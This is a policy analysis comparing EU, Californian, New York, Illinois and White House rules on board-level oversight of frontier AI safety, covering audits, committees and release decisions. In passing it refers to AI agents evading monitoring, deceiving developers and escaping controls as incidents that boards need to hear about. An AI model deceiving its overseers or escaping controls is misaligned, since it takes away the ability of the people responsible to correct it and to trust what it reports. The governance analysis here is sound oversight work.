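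False assurance is harder to guard against. A poor audit can be worse than none, because directors who have read a clean report may stop asking questions and staff may take less care, as they might with an ethics board. Schuett notes that companies may also value the appearance of an outside audit more than its substance. In the invented case, the auditors could have accepted the evaluation team's list of tests, found a log for each one and reported full compliance. To judge a clean result, the directors would need to know where the list came from, what the auditors had not seen and whether the auditors' check could have found a failure.

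## Laws, codes and pledges that ask for board oversight of AI

Most developers could leave internal auditors out of their safety frameworks because no rule required them to include any. That began to change in July 2025, when the European Union published a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier AI, and six American companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. The European code and the accord call for a board committee or a similar body to oversee safety. The state laws mostly let each company choose its own arrangements, as long as it publishes and follows them.

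### Four jobs in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turned that duty into detailed steps. Their chapter on safety and security divides responsibility for these risks into four jobs:

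- Oversight belongs to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another "suitable independent body".
- Ownership belongs to the executives who run research or product development, because their work creates the risks.
- Support and monitoring belong to at least one other senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board or the independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate.

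Ownership, monitoring and assurance correspond to the three lines of defence in banking. Under the code, a developer is presumed to have complied if it fills all four jobs in this way. A developer can divide the work differently to suit its structure, and a small company can make one director mainly responsible for oversight.

Keeping monitoring separate from research could be awkward for Anthropic, which has signed the code. Jared Kaplan became its Responsible Scaling Officer while he was its chief science officer, so he would not fit the code's description of the monitoring job. Anthropic could give that job to another executive or argue that its own arrangement works equally well.

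The code is less demanding about independence. It has no test for whether a body is independent and no rule on who appoints the members, so a developer might try to count an internal council of executives as independent. It also does not require the board to approve the dismissal of the monitoring executive, whereas the OCC's standards require this for a bank's risk officer. The code mentions protection from retaliation only among its examples of a healthy risk culture, although European whistleblower law applies separately.

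### What the board receives and what the regulator receives

The code guarantees directors little information. Someone must assure them that the company's risk management is adequate, but the code sets no timetable for this and does not require staff to send them test results.

A developer must give much more information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must submit a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what could make that judgment wrong and how it decided to proceed. The developer also includes the results of relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each.

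A board could ask for the same report before the release. A director who knows machine learning, such as Kolter at OpenAI, could read the samples and notice that a test was too easy. But under the code, the company decides whether directors see the report.

If a developer judges the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The code gives neither the board committee nor the monitoring executive a veto over that judgment. The AI Act gives the formal power to overrule management to the Commission, which can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

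A developer must also review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that its models' risks may be unacceptable. The server crash at OpenAI in July 2026 might have been such a warning. A review would have helped the safety committee only if staff had recognised the crash as a near miss and sent the directors their findings.

### Who signed the code

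The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta had declined to sign and that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

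Signing is voluntary, and a company can withdraw at any time, but the AI Act applies either way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a developer that does not follow the code must show that it complies with the Act in some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta therefore does not need a board committee for AI risk, but it may have to explain what it has instead.

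The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of these developers' worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20bn in annual turnover, the maximum would be $600m.

### California and the duty to publish a process

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", and what "internal governance practices" they use to carry out the framework.

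The law does not require an independent person to take part in that decision, but it does require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework says the chief executive will review the tests and decide alone, the developer complies when the chief executive does so. But if the framework promises that a committee of independent directors will approve every dangerous model, and the chief executive releases one without asking the committee, the company has broken the law and could pay up to $1m for the violation.

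SB 53 makes good promises enforceable, but that also gives cautious company lawyers a reason to promise less. Critics of OpenAI made a similar complaint about the separate framework the company published to satisfy the law. Developers must publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a developer weakens a promise.

One provision requires developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them. Under this provision, OpenAI's safety committee could have heard about the agents' messages, but only if an employee had thought them serious enough to report, and possibly up to three months late.

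The law's rules on reporting incidents to the state are even less likely to produce an early warning. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Many of the warning signs in 2026 might have fallen outside these definitions, so a board committee needs a lower reporting threshold than the state's.

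Two other California bills deal with auditing. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. Neither bill, in those versions, required developers to hire an auditor or create a board committee.

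### New York's rules and Illinois's auditors

As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles California's SB 53. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the two with parts of the AI Act as laws that generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. The RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but like SB 53, it lets the company choose who decides on a release.

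Illinois's SB 315 requires developers with more than $500m in annual revenue to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York had an equivalent. The bill passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to five, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

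If a developer promises in its framework that directors will review every dangerous model, an auditor could compare the list of releases with the committee's minutes to find any that the committee did not review. If the framework lets the chief executive decide alone, the auditor can confirm only that the chief executive made the decision, so an independent audit does not guarantee an independent decision.

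The auditor's independence also depends partly on who hires and pays it. If managers choose the firm and negotiate its fee, it has a reason not to upset them. A board committee could take over both tasks and ask for the full report, as audit committees commonly do with financial auditors.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging regulatory model common to the three states, to which Illinois adds the audit and stronger duties on internal whistleblower reports. OpenAI has endorsed this approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Uniform rules are convenient for a company that operates across states, and these rules would also leave its management free to decide how much power its directors have over a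 release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page with four commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them. Each company commits to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure the models do not hack into systems. Each will also "empower an internal team" to check that these controls work, and have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them.

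The fourth commitment is to designate "an independent committee of the board of directors". The committee will receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors, and will "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

On paper, this gives directors better information than the European code does, because the auditors report to them and they also hear from the people running the controls. It covers training as well as deployment, which is when OpenAI's agents caused most of their trouble in 2026. It could change a lot at Google, Meta and xAI, whose published policies gave directors little or no part in decisions about models.

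However, the accord does not define independence, require any expertise on the committee or set a deadline for telling directors about an incident. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The committee has to make sure that problems get fixed, but the accord does not give it the power to hold back a model until they are, so a board would have to grant that power.

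It is unclear which committee OpenAI would use. OpenAI could reasonably treat the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee as the one the accord requires, or set up another with weaker powers on the company's board.

The accord is voluntary, and nobody can fine a company for breaking it. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), though the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

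The accord could still have some legal effect in Delaware, because a new committee's minutes and reports could give shareholders evidence for a claim that directors breached their duty of oversight.

Government officials and the signatories met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to have" a board committee meet by 31 January as well to review compliance.

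If a company has no safety committee yet, management may therefore choose the auditor a month before the first meeting of the directors who are supposed to receive the auditor's reports. Those directors could replace the auditor later. OpenAI already had a safety committee, but the company counts its four embedded assessors towards the accord even though several have limited access to staff.

The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The companies know their own systems best and may be able to write useful standards quickly, but they would also help decide what their auditors look for.

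### The requirements compared

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Yes, or another independent body | Not required | Not required | Not required | Yes, and independent |
| Expertise of directors | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Protection of the risk officer | Separate from research and products, but no rule on dismissal | No such officer required; protects some employees who report dangers | No such officer required | No such officer required; protects employees who report dangers | None |
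| Audit | Internal audit or equivalent, with outside audit as appropriate | Not required, but the company must describe its use of third parties | Not required | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Internal team and outside auditor |
| Power to stop a release | No veto for the committee; the Commission can restrict a model under the AI Act | None for directors | None for directors | None for directors | None stated |
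| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, under the AI Act | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | None |

None of the five requires a director who understands AI, although Regulation YY requires a risk expert on a large bank's committee. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware go further than any of the general rules do on the power to stop a release, but they apply only to OpenAI.

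### Whether to prescribe a company's structure

Supporters of prescribing a structure can point out that regulators have few alternatives. Regulators cannot set an AI equivalent of a bank's capital ratio while nobody agrees on how to measure catastrophic risk, but they can check fairly easily whether a committee exists, who is on it and whether it received the test results.

Voluntary structures are also easy to weaken. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, dropped the directors' monthly risk report. A company that keeps a strong committee may move more slowly than competitors without one, whereas a law would put the same burden on every company.

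Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles, including safety, accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment. It also questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. Outside critics can read a company's published framework and object that the chief executive has too much power, but they cannot delay a model's release.

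The main objection to structural rules is that a company can comply with them without becoming any safer. Lehman had a risk committee, and Aebi and colleagues found that banks with such a committee did worse in the financial crisis unless the committee met often. A developer could appoint three busy directors, give them a short briefing every quarter and cite the committee as proof that it takes safety seriously.

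A single rule may also not suit every company. If a law allowed only the company's own directors on the safety committee, OpenAI would have to remove Kolter, the member most clearly independent of its business. At Alphabet, a group-wide committee might spend most of its time on advertising and competition law. Strictly requiring both expertise and independence could also leave seats empty, because people who understand frontier models well enough to question a test have often worked for a developer or own shares in one.

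The European code tries to avoid this rigidity by describing a standard structure and letting companies use another if it is suitable. This works only if the AI Office can tell whether an alternative is suitable or just convenient for the company. The attorneys general who enforce the American state laws mostly step in after something has gone wrong, so they would find a flexible rule harder to police than bank supervisors would.

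A narrower law could let each company choose its oversight structure and regulate only what directors must be told. It might require management to send them the full test results and any objection from the safety staff before a release, and to report within days any incident in which a model escaped its controls. A company could comply whether it had a committee like OpenAI's, a board like Anthropic's or an ordinary risk committee. The directors could still approve a dangerous model, but they could not claim to have been unaware of the warning signs.
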